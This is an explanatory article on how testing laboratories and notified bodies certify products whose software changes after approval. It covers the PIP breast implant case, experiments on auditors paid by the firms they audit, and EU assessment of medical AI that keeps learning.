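# Third-party testing laboratories and their failures when certifying software that changes

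## How certification works and why changing software strains it

In third-party certification, an organisation independent of both seller and buyer examines a product and states in writing that it meets published requirements. Governments require certification before sale for many goods whose faults buyers cannot easily see, such as pacemakers and radio transmitters. For other goods it is voluntary, and sellers obtain it because customers ask for it. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means any procedure for checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements.

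Certification developed for manufactured goods that left the factory in their final state. But a maker can replace software overnight in products that people already own, while the certificate still describes the version that a third party examined months or years before. Regulators of medical devices, voting machines, cryptographic equipment and cars have had to decide how far a certificate still applies after such a change. Third-party evaluators of AI models have recently begun to face the same question.

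### From standard to certificate

A wireless router sold in the United States goes through most of the usual steps. It contains a radio transmitter, so it needs certification under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. Those rules are the standard, the document that sets out what the product must do. The later steps check only what the standard covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers the electrical safety of its cord but not of its heating element, so the pot could honestly pass every test and still be dangerous.

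The manufacturer chooses a testing laboratory, sends it a router and pays for the testing. The laboratory measures how much power the router transmits and on which frequencies, and writes a report. In the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps use, a test report is only evidence. A certification body reviews it and decides whether to issue a certificate. For radio equipment, the FCC leaves this decision to private companies it has approved, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one of these as well. One organisation may do both jobs. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, for example, requires the private laboratories it recognises to meet the international standards for both testing and certification.

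Surveillance begins once the router is on sale. The FCC requires its certification bodies to obtain samples of certified products from the supplier or the market, check them again, and report each year on what they found and what they did about failures. Many other schemes do less, and some have no surveillance.

Accreditation bodies check the laboratories themselves. They send expert assessors and formally recognise that a laboratory or certification body is competent. *Why accredited providers are the right choice* (2022), a leaflet from the British accreditor UKAS, says that accreditation gives assurance that a laboratory can carry out specified tests. An accredited laboratory can still write a wrong report, because accreditation covers only its ability to do those tests. Accreditors follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. No higher body accredits them, so they declare their own compliance,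 and accreditors from other countries visit to evaluate them.

The European Union runs a variant of this chain through notified bodies, which are private or state-owned organisations that a member state has designated to assess products before they may carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The European Commission's handbook on these rules, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), bars notified bodies from designing, making or selling the products they assess and from advising anyone who does. Their staff must be free of commercial and financial pressure. Yet manufacturers may choose any body with the right designation, in any member state. The guide describes the work as "a service to the manufacturers in an area of public interest", so notified bodies have to serve both manufacturers and the public, whose interests can conflict.

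The country that designates a notified body also oversees it. For medical devices, national authorities assess each candidate with experts from other European countries, according to the European Commission's *Notified bodies* page. Under guidance from the EU's committee of medical-device regulators, the MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), a complete re-assessment follows every four years. Many simpler products don't need a notified body, because the law lets the manufacturer run the checks and sign a declaration alone.

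### What a test, a certificate and an audit can each see

Three international standards govern the outside organizations in this chain. They cover different activities, though people often speak of them as if they were grades of the same thing. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems, which are a company's procedures for running some part of its business, such as quality control.

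A laboratory tests how a product behaves. It can detect a router transmitting too strongly, but its findings cover only the unit it received, in the modes it switched on. A product certifier works mostly from documents, including the laboratory's report, and has to judge whether evidence about one sample supports a statement about thousands of units. Under some schemes, the certifier also inspects the factory or samples the output. An auditor of a quality system examines how the company works, including who approves design changes, what records the engineers keep and how complaints are handled. The auditor may learn a good deal about how the next version will be developed, which the laboratory cannot, but may not test the router at all.

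EU law combines these views in eight "modules", A to H, which legislators choose from according to the product and its risks. In module B, EU-type examination, a notified body examines a specimen or a design and certifies the type. Another module must follow to show that the units produced match that type. Under module C the manufacturer checks this itself; under module D a notified body assesses the production quality system; under module F a notified body tests every unit or a statistical sample. Module H requires no specimen and relies on an audit of the company's whole quality system, from design to final inspection. The European Commission recommends type examination for complex mass-produced goods partly because it is cheap, since the type needs approval only once and each unit then only has to conform to it. That saving makes sense for a casting or a circuit board, but software can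 stop conforming to the approved type after the unit has been sold.

### What changes after the certificate

A certificate has to identify the product it covers. A model number is enough for a kettle, but a product that runs software is best identified by its version and configuration, meaning which features are switched on and which settings are in force. EU rules also tie compliance to a date. A product must meet the requirements that apply when its maker places it on the market, and each unit can be placed on the market only once. An update to a router already in someone's home arrives after that date.

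The smallest kind of change is the patch, a correction to a few lines of code, often to close a security hole. Its author intends everything else to stay the same, and usually it does. Changing a setting involves no new code. *Artificial Intelligence*, Cobbaert's chapter in a handbook on regulating medical software, gives the example of a program that screens airport passengers for tuberculosis. The program is a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. But the airport may move its threshold, so that the program catches more infected passengers and wrongly stops more healthy ones. The published accuracy figures then no longer describe the program, even though the software is the same.

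A remote update reaches every device at once over a network and may carry a patch or an entirely new function. Unlike an update installed by a technician, it requires no visit, so an inspector who has already examined the product has no occasion to notice that it has changed.

Software that learns from data adds two further kinds of change. In periodic retraining, developers train a model on newer examples and release the result as a new version. The program code may not change at all, because the model's numerical parameters determine its behaviour, so a reviewer learns very little from the list of code changes. Cobbaert distinguishes global change, in which all customers receive the same retrained model, from local change, in which each customer's copy changes separately. For example, a hospital might retrain its copy of a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,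 after its laboratory starts recording two additional blood measurements. If several hospitals retrain their copies, one certificate covers a different model at each.

In continual learning, a model changes while in use, without anyone issuing a release. Cobbaert gives the example of a program that calculates doses for a patient with Parkinson's disease and adjusts itself as the disease advances over months or years. A laboratory has no version number to put on a certificate for such a program, because each patient's copy differs from the others and changes over time.

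### Four ways to deal with a change

The strictest approach is to test every new version, which keeps the certificate accurate but delays each release. If a maker issues a release every month and each assessment takes six months, its customers are always running software six releases old, with any security holes the maker has since fixed. Some makers will respond by fixing less. Under this rule, no one examines the harm done while a better version waits to be tested. The rule also can't be applied to continual learning, where there are no versions to submit.

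Most regimes therefore let the maker judge which changes are minor and send only the significant ones for a new assessment. Cobbaert describes this as the manufacturer's duty under medical-device law. For EU products generally, the European Commission treats a software update as maintenance if it does not affect compliance with the requirements. An update substantially modifies a product if three conditions are all met: it changes the original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk; and the product is made available, or put into service, in its altered form. Even then, the maker has to repeat only the tests that the change affects.

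Read literally, that test leaves some gaps. An update that raises the risk without changing function or performance does not meet the first condition. The last condition suits an overhauled machine going back on sale better than a patch sent to a device already in use. The larger problem is that the person who made the change also classifies it, and if they classify it as "minor", they report nothing to anyone outside. Many small changes, each harmless compared with the one before, can also make a product very different from the certified version without any single change requiring a new assessment.

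A third approach is for the assessor to approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The plan states what the maker may want to change and within what limits. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this a predetermined change control plan. Cobbaert divides it into two parts. A change envelope sets the limits, such as a minimum share of sick patients that the program must detect, and an algorithm change protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain and check the result. This is the only one of the four responses that gives continual learning a definite limit. It depends on the assessor having picked the right measures at the outset, since a model can stay above its minimum on average while getting worse for a group that nobody measured separately. Unless someone else checks later, only the maker confirms that each change stayed inside the envelope. Cobbaert, writing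 in about 2021, could find no standard for drafting an algorithm change protocol.

The remaining option is to certify the maker's update process, as vehicle regulators now do. This extends the quality-system audit from the factory floor to software releases. Auditors check that the company tracks which version is in which product, tests software before release and can withdraw a bad version. This approach can handle any number of updates, but software may reach millions of users without an outsider having run it, and a company can still make a bad decision while following excellent procedures.

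Real regimes mix these responses. Under every response except full retesting, the faster a product changes, the more the outside body depends on the maker's own account of it.

### Capture, and failures that resemble it

When a certified product turns out to be unsafe, critics often blame regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. The term owes much to the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise and lobby, while the millions of people who each lose a little will not. Stigler listed subsidies, help in fixing prices and barriers against new competitors among the things firms want from the state. On this view, a captured certification regime might be very strict, if established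 firms can afford the tests and newcomers cannot.

The theory makes capture easy to allege, because almost any rule benefits some firm. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. An accuser should give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it. A bad outcome that happens to suit the industry meets at most part of this test.

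Laboratory shopping means choosing the laboratory most likely to pass a product. It is possible only when laboratories differ in strictness and makers know which ones are lenient. EU rules discourage it by requiring notified bodies to tell one another which products they have refused and who made them. But a maker can avoid a refusal by asking around first and applying only to the most lenient body. Test gaming means improving a product's test result without improving the product that users get, for example by tuning a device to the exact conditions of a published test or building it to recognise them.

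A router might pass at the laboratory but transmit well above the legal limit in people's homes for several reasons. The laboratory's staff may have calibrated the meter badly. That is incompetence, and it should make some sound routers fail as well as letting some bad ones pass. Able staff may have had time to check only two of the router's twelve operating modes, which is a lack of resources. The manufacturer may have deceived the laboratory by supplying a unit with special software, in which case the laboratory measured correctly. Or the laboratory may have seen the excess and recorded a lower figure to keep a customer. This is a conflict of interest, which can arise when the client pays the laboratory, even if nobody influences the regulator. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them. Capture in Carpenter and Moss's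 sense would require something more, such as evidence that router makers had lobbied the regulator into giving up checks on units bought in shops. These causes need different remedies. More money would help an overworked laboratory but wouldn't stop manufacturers from supplying doctored samples, which requires testers to buy their own units.

When stricter EU rules for medical devices and diagnostic tests took effect in 2021 and 2022, few notified bodies had been designated to apply them, and certification was delayed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 designated bodies for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests. It attributes limited capacity and uneven oversight to a slow and fragmented designation process, and says the uneven oversight led bodies to assess similar products differently. The delays hurt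 manufacturers, so a shortage of qualified assessors explains them much better than capture does, though the differences between bodies do give manufacturers a reason to shop around.

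## Inspectors paid by the manufacturer, from breast implants to a field experiment

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold almost a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and, later, the design of the implants. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, as EU law lets every device maker do. Critics of that arrangement often cite the case, but French courts held that TÜV Rheinland's auditors carelessly missed something they should have noticed, which doesn't show that anyone deliberately ignored problems to keep a customer. Better evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who hired and paid the auditors and measured the effect.

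### How PIP passed its audits

In September 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, its highest risk class for medical devices, and implants already on sale had to be reassessed before March 2004. PIP used full quality assurance, a version of module H in which the notified body also reads a design dossier describing the product and how it should perform. The notified body had to visit the factory at least once before approving the quality system, and return periodically to check that the manufacturer still followed it. The directive then in force, 93/42, also allowed notified bodies to visit unannounced, run tests during those visits, and demand any information they could justify needing. It left them much discretion over whether to use those powers.

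TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the implant's design, whose dossier named a gel from the supplier Nusil. By then PIP had already started using a cheaper gel of its own. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, dates the switch to October 2002, based on the criminal investigation. The design certificate was therefore wrong about at least part of PIP's output on the day TÜV Rheinland issued it, whereas certificates for software often go out of date later.

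PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that auditors were coming. They also removed purchases of it from the purchasing database. But they left the entries for Nusil gel unchanged. Those entries showed that orders had fallen sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of these implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts thirteen inspections by TÜV Rheinland between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

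The French agency for the safety of health products, now called ANSM, inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that the company had made many implants with a gel other than the one in the dossier. The comparison with TÜV Rheinland is a little unfair, because the agency's inspectors had more information. By TÜV Rheinland's account, the rupture rate of PIP's implants rose above the average for such implants only at the end of 2009. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. When a Marseille court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other managers, the agency credited its inspection with exposing the fraud. An appeal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2016.

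Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at about 400,000 worldwide, most of them in Latin America. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had them removed. French health authorities reported in 2015 that 7,500 had had problems such as leaks, infections or inflammation.

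### When an auditor has to look further

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that a notified body's work serves to satisfy the conditions for selling a device, not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything improper. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

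The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*. The court agreed with Schmitt that notified bodies take part in order to protect the people who use the devices, but it accepted much of TÜV Rheinland's position on their duties. A notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. It did have to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand. The court thought that auditors' duty to suspend or withdraw bad certificates would be a "dead letter" without that limit on their discretion. It left national law to determine whether patients could claim compensation for a breach.

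Under this rule, the evidence may be in records that the auditor has no duty to open. The rule works well enough when a warning comes from outside, such as a run of complaints from surgeons, but if a manufacturer hides things competently, the auditor may never have a reason to look. In June 2017 the German Federal Court dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs on which TÜV Rheinland should have acted.

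French judges applied the same rule to the same company and reached the opposite result, apparently mainly because they had different facts. The German courts relied on a finding that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and had never inspected PIP's business records. On those facts, the auditors saw nothing suspicious. The French courts had statements in which the auditors told criminal investigators that they had checked the purchasing department, which would mean they had already been looking at the warning sign.

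### TÜV Rheinland in the French courts

French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV Rheinland in litigation lasting more than a decade. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ordered the company to pay each claimant €3,000. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that decision in July 2015, and Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to pay the money back. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled the appeal ruling. According to a written government answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, it did so because the judges in Aix had not asked what the auditors would have learned about PIP's purchases of Nusil gel by examining its accounts.

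In a second group of cases, the Aix court found TÜV Rheinland liable in February 2021. According to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), comparing the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier with the number of implants it had made would have shown an obvious mismatch over several years. That would have called for a surprise visit, which would have exposed the gel PIP hid during announced visits. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their papers did not show that they had received the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

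TÜV Rheinland objected that this comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant. To match gel to products, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much each implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that no auditor does this without a reason to suspect fraud. That is a fair general point about auditing, and it might excuse the auditors for 2002 and 2003, when stock could have explained a fall in orders. The argument is much less persuasive for 2004, when PIP bought no approved gel and still made 20,000 implants. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in May 2023 on this ground, adding that the auditors could have confirmed the problem simply by asking Nusil about its deliveries.

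The same judgment struck down most of the rest of the Aix decision. The Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and, by their own findings, the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the Cour de cassation also rejected a Paris ruling that had limited liability to the period after 1 September 2006. The court sent all these cases to the appeal court in Lyon. The 2023 judgments therefore settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault and left the Lyon court to decide which years the fault covers and what the company owes. Individual awards may be well above the provisional €3,000. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes a case in which the Aix court awarded thirteen women between €7,000 and €37,000 each. *Product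 Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) lists two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, which again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to carry out inspections that might have revealed the defect.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it along with everyone else, giving its auditors extensive paperwork on the approved gel and systematically hiding every trace of the other one. It adds that the rules required it to verify procedures but not to test finished products. The criminal courts agreed that it was a victim. They convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland as well as deceiving the women, and that decision has been final since 2018. This is compatible with the civil judgments, because the auditors could still have caught the deception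 with the records they had.

### A fake hip and a fruit net

In the PIP case, one notified body failed to detect one fraud. Journalists have twice tested a separate question, whether a manufacturer could find a notified body that would knowingly ask less of it.

In 2012 reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, invented a Chinese manufacturer and a hip replacement. Deborah Cohen described the investigation in the BMJ article *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation*. The imaginary hip had a metal ball in a metal socket and the same dangerous features as real hips that had left the market after shedding metal debris into patients. The reporters posed as the manufacturer's representatives, approached notified bodies, and found some willing to approve it.

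A manufacturer looking for a lenient assessor could do the same before applying anywhere, and so leave no refusals on record. Surgeons and regulators already knew about the faults of the type of product the reporters were offering, so the bodies that said yes cannot easily claim ignorance.

Jet Schouten, a Dutch television journalist, ran a cruder test. She took a net of the kind used to sell mandarin oranges, wrote a product file for it, and presented it to notified bodies as a surgical mesh for women with a prolapse. Three of them gave encouraging answers. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists retold the story in 2018 in the Implant Files, its investigation of the medical-device industry. The episode reveals less than the hip case about shopping among assessors, because the three answers were similar. It does show that a product can advance toward approval on a plausible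 file when nobody asks to examine a sample.

Neither product received a certificate, and a body that was encouraging in a first conversation could still have refused one. The journalists also chose whom to approach and which answers to publish. Their results show that lenient bodies existed, but not how many there were or how often real manufacturers sought them out.

### Changing who pays in Gujarat

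Since 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measures the pollutants in the factory's chimneys and waste water and sends the results to the state regulator, which can close a plant or cut off its electricity. Normally the factory picks and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues persuaded the regulator to try a different arrangement for two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

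The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of about a fifth of the audited sites. In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for auditors whose readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

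The old system provided almost no useful information. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they wanted to please clients without attracting attention, since incompetent measurement would have produced errors in both directions.

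Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Factories responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, averaged across pollutants, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the biggest reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its severe penalties for extreme cases, so these factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

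Because factories were assigned to the new rules at random, the gap between the two groups is strong evidence that the package as a whole worked. It is much harder to tell which part caused the improvement. From the first year, auditors in the treatment group no longer depended on the factory for their next contract, received a fee that covered the cost of the job, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Any one of these changes could account for most of the improvement. The accuracy bonus came a year later, so one can compare reports from before and after it, but every treated factory got it at the same time, and by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat checks were real. Separating these effects more cleanly would have required more groups, such as one in which factories still chose and paid their auditors but the engineers repeated the measurements.

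Many auditors worked for factories in both groups, and the same people reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A companion experiment by the same economists suggests that extra checking has limited value by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how Gujarat's regulator doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the regulator already knew which factories were the worst offenders and the additional visits mostly went to others.

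Evidence that isolates the effect of who pays comes from finance. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In the early 1970s Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds, while its competitor Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its grades were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The switch was not random, but other changes in the bond market should have affected both agencies. The higher grades were not necessarily wrong.

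It also matters whether customers can choose their inspector. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues studied some 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In such a market, even an honest inspector can feel pressure to be lenient, and strict inspectors slowly lose business.

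These studies make it likely that inspectors are biased when the client chooses and pays them, and that the bias can be large. Its size among notified bodies is unknown. The Gujarat reform was possible because a pollution reading is a number that a second team can check a few weeks later. Much of a notified body's work consists of judgements on which two honest assessors may disagree, such as whether a quality system is adequate. A central pool could still pay for that work, but bonuses for accuracy would be hard to calculate. Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the reform in 2015, when it made random assignment of auditors a rule.

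### Surprise visits and lighter surveillance

The EU's reforms after PIP changed the checks but not the market for them. In September 2013 the European Commission issued a recommendation to notified bodies on how to audit. In the part of the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, the Commission noted that there was no established practice for unannounced audits and offered practical guidance on arranging them. It asked for at least one such audit every three years, with two auditors on site for at least a day. In the same month it introduced the joint assessments that bring foreign experts into the designation of notified bodies. These are aimed at the problem that the fake hip exposed, since the presence of foreign experts makes it harder for a national authority to remain lenient with its own notified bodies.

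Under the Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the old directive in 2021, a notified body must audit each manufacturer at least once a year with notice and at least once every five years without notice. During the unannounced audit, it must test samples from the production line or check devices taken from the market. For class III devices, its surveillance must include, where appropriate, a check that the quantities of material a manufacturer has bought match the number of devices it has finished, a comparison TÜV Rheinland had called unreasonable. The regulation also bars a lead auditor from handling the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, so the EU has adopted something like Gujarat's repeat measurements without its random assignment or central pool.

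The European Commission reported in December 2025 that the stricter rules had improved safety and transparency but that compliance costs were often disproportionate, and it proposed to simplify the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed term. Instead, notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the device's risk. Experts from the Commission and other member states would also be more closely involved in the regular monitoring of notified bodies.

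Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, answered with a more detailed scheme in June 2026. Its *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) would sort manufacturers, or groups of their devices, into three levels of surveillance. All would start at the highest level. After three years without a warning sign, a manufacturer could drop to the medium level, and after six to the lowest, with fewer or lighter audits at each step. The warning signs include serious incidents traced to the device, major or repeated failures at audit, late corrections and incomplete safety reports. Any of them could send the manufacturer straight back up, and the notified body could investigate at any time if it had a specific reason.

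Spending auditors' time on the firms that cause trouble seems sensible, and the Gujarat inspections give this some support, since random extra visits there achieved little. But a successful fraud also produces a good audit record. PIP's auditors found no breaches, and TÜV Rheinland's lawyers argued that from 2002 to 2007 PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' did, at a cumulative rate of around 0.04%. A company with that history might well have earned lighter surveillance in the middle of the fraud. Much would depend on whether the remaining audits were unannounced and included the purchasing records. Team-NB's list of warning signs also includes credible information from people who came across it at work, which some of PIP's employees had for more than seven years.

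## European notified bodies and medical software that learns

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software, but it assumes that a notified body can examine a device in a settled state and then rule on later changes one at a time. Software that learns from new patients' data may never reach a settled state. In 2022 Germany's notified bodies said they could not, in principle, certify software that keeps learning in use, though they have since softened this position. The EU's AI Act also lets manufacturers have some changes assessed in advance, but that part of the Act will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

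### How a notified body assesses a program

The regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but they need a notified body for class IIa and above. Software that suggests a diagnosis or a treatment regularly falls into class IIa or higher, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads the technical documentation, in which the manufacturer describes the device's purpose, design and risks and presents evidence that it works. For software, this evidence must show that it performs repeatably, reliably and in line with its intended use.

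A notified body assesses a different share of files depending on the device's class. In class III it assesses the file of every device. Before issuing a certificate for most class IIb devices, it has to assess only one representative file per group of similar devices, and in class IIa only one per broader category. A manufacturer with five similar class IIa programs could therefore start selling all of them after the notified body had read one file. The same sampling will apply to AI under the AI Act, according to MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's committee of device regulators and its AI Board (MDCG, 2025).

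### Which changes need approval

When a notified body has certified a device's own file, Section 4.10 of the regulation's Annex IX requires the manufacturer to get approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, its performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. According to *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an article by two lawyers at the law firm Hogan Lovells, the manufacturer first tells the notified body what it plans to change. The body then decides whether the device needs a complete new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate, for which it reviews just the change.

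If the notified body has approved the quality system but reviewed only a sample of the files, section 2.4 applies instead. That section covers only substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices under it, so it leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement.

"Could affect" is a broad phrase, and manufacturers have for years relied on guidance to narrow it. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023), a recommendation published by the German engineering association VDE, lists examples that a group of notified-body regulators gave in 2014. Substantial changes included a new algorithm that affects diagnosis or therapy, the addition or removal of an alarm, and the replacement of a user's input by an automatic feedback loop, but not a slightly different screen layout. Later researchers applied the same approach to AI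 models and counted even an improved recognition rate as significant.

Suppose a program reads CT scans of the brain's blood vessels in an emergency department and flags likely blockages so that a radiologist reads those scans first. A notified body has certified its technical file. Every month the manufacturer retrains the model on new scans, tests it and sends hospitals a locked release. The first four updates might go as follows.

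| Update | What the manufacturer decides | What the notified body decides |
|---|---|---|
| January: corrects the date format in the printed report | The change is minor. It records its reasons and releases the update. | Nothing, though an auditor may read the record later. |
| February: retrained on more scans of the same kind; finds more blockages but raises more false alarms | The change could affect performance. It submits the update before release. | Probably that a supplement is enough, after reviewing the test results. |
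| March: retrained to read scans from a second company's scanner | The change could affect performance. It submits the update before release. | Whether a supplement is enough or a new assessment is needed. |
| April: extended from adults to children | The intended purpose has changed. It submits the update before release. | Probably that the program needs a new assessment. |

The manufacturer always decides first whether an update is minor. If it wrongly treated February's update as minor, the notified body would find out only if an auditor happened to pick that record. Retraining is meant to change performance, so an honest manufacturer would find that nearly every monthly update, like February's, was more than minor. It might well retrain every month in its own offices but submit a version only once or twice a year, and hospitals that bought the second company's scanner would have to wait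 for it.

If the program instead learned inside each hospital, there would be no releases, so the manufacturer would have no obvious time to tell the notified body about changes.

### The German notified bodies' position

The German Notified Bodies Alliance (IG-NB) publishes a questionnaire for manufacturers of AI devices. In the 2022 version, which Prinz and colleagues quote, IG-NB distinguished static AI, which has finished learning before use, from dynamic AI, which continues to learn in the field. It considered static AI certifiable in principle and dynamic AI "not certifiable in principle". The monthly program above would count as static because each release is locked, but the version that learns inside the hospital would count as dynamic and fall under the refusal.

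IG-NB reasoned that a manufacturer has to validate a system against its intended use, which requires a defined state of development to test. Taylor Wessing gave a procedural explanation for the position in October 2023. If every significant change must go to the notified body, a model that keeps changing would in theory require constant notices and possibly new certifications, which is impractical.

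More assessors or a quicker form would help with the stream of notices, but not with the separate problem of validation. A good test result for Monday's model is weak evidence about Friday's unless the manufacturer can also provide evidence about every state the model might reach in between.

In November 2024, IG-NB and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, jointly issued a new version of the questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), which replaced the outright refusal with a condition. Notified bodies still do not consider self-learning devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the scope of the validation described in its file. Each body decides case by case. Learning that changes performance beyond a threshold may still count as a significant change, but the questionnaire does not define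 the threshold.

Some products could probably meet the condition. The questionnaire asks manufacturers whether they have defined operational limits, such as dose limits, and how they ensure that the system stays within them. A program that adjusts the doses of a patient with Parkinson's disease might qualify if its doses could never leave the range the manufacturer had tested. Such a limit is harder to set for a program that reads scans, because its dangerous error is a missed blockage, which no simple range of permitted outputs excludes. The manufacturer would have to keep checking the program's answers against those of radiologists and stop the learning when the two diverged.

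The new version also made the position a European one, since Team-NB's members work well beyond Germany. It left out the AI Act's specific requirements, which the two associations promised to cover in a later, comprehensive revision.

### Assessing the change before it happens

In July 2023, Prinz and colleagues had proposed a way around the German refusal, which they called "anticipatory" conformity assessment. By their account, no continuously learning system had approval as a medical device in the EU at the time. Under their proposal, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, modelled on the American one, for the notified body to approve along with the original file.

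Their worked example is also a program that looks for blocked vessels in brain scans. Its manufacturer plans to let the model learn from a second company's scanner during its first six months in use. The plan sets quality criteria for the new images, gives radiologists a fixed period to review them for blockages, and lists the performance measures the manufacturer will monitor. If one falls below a critical value, an automatic alarm goes off and staff follow set instructions. The notified body concludes that the changes are significant and would normally need a new assessment, but it approves the changes because it considers these controls sufficient. If the manufacturer later added patients of a different age group, it would have to return to the notified body.

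The paper argued that the existing device rules already allowed software to change without a second assessment if the notified body had already examined the risk to patients, because the purpose of a second assessment is to re-examine that risk. The regulation does require repeatable results, but the paper interpreted this as requiring the same input to give the same output between one change and the next. If repeatability meant that a program could never change, even a security patch would break the rule. Taylor Wessing disagreed about the law and thought legislators would have to amend the regulation.

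The argument about repeatability is convincing for updates that arrive as separate versions. It is weaker for a model that changes after every scan, which may have no stable period "between changes". The argument about purpose goes a little too far. A notified body that approves a plan has examined how the manufacturer will test a future model, but not the results, which do not exist yet. In the ordinary procedure, it would examine the results before the new model reached patients.

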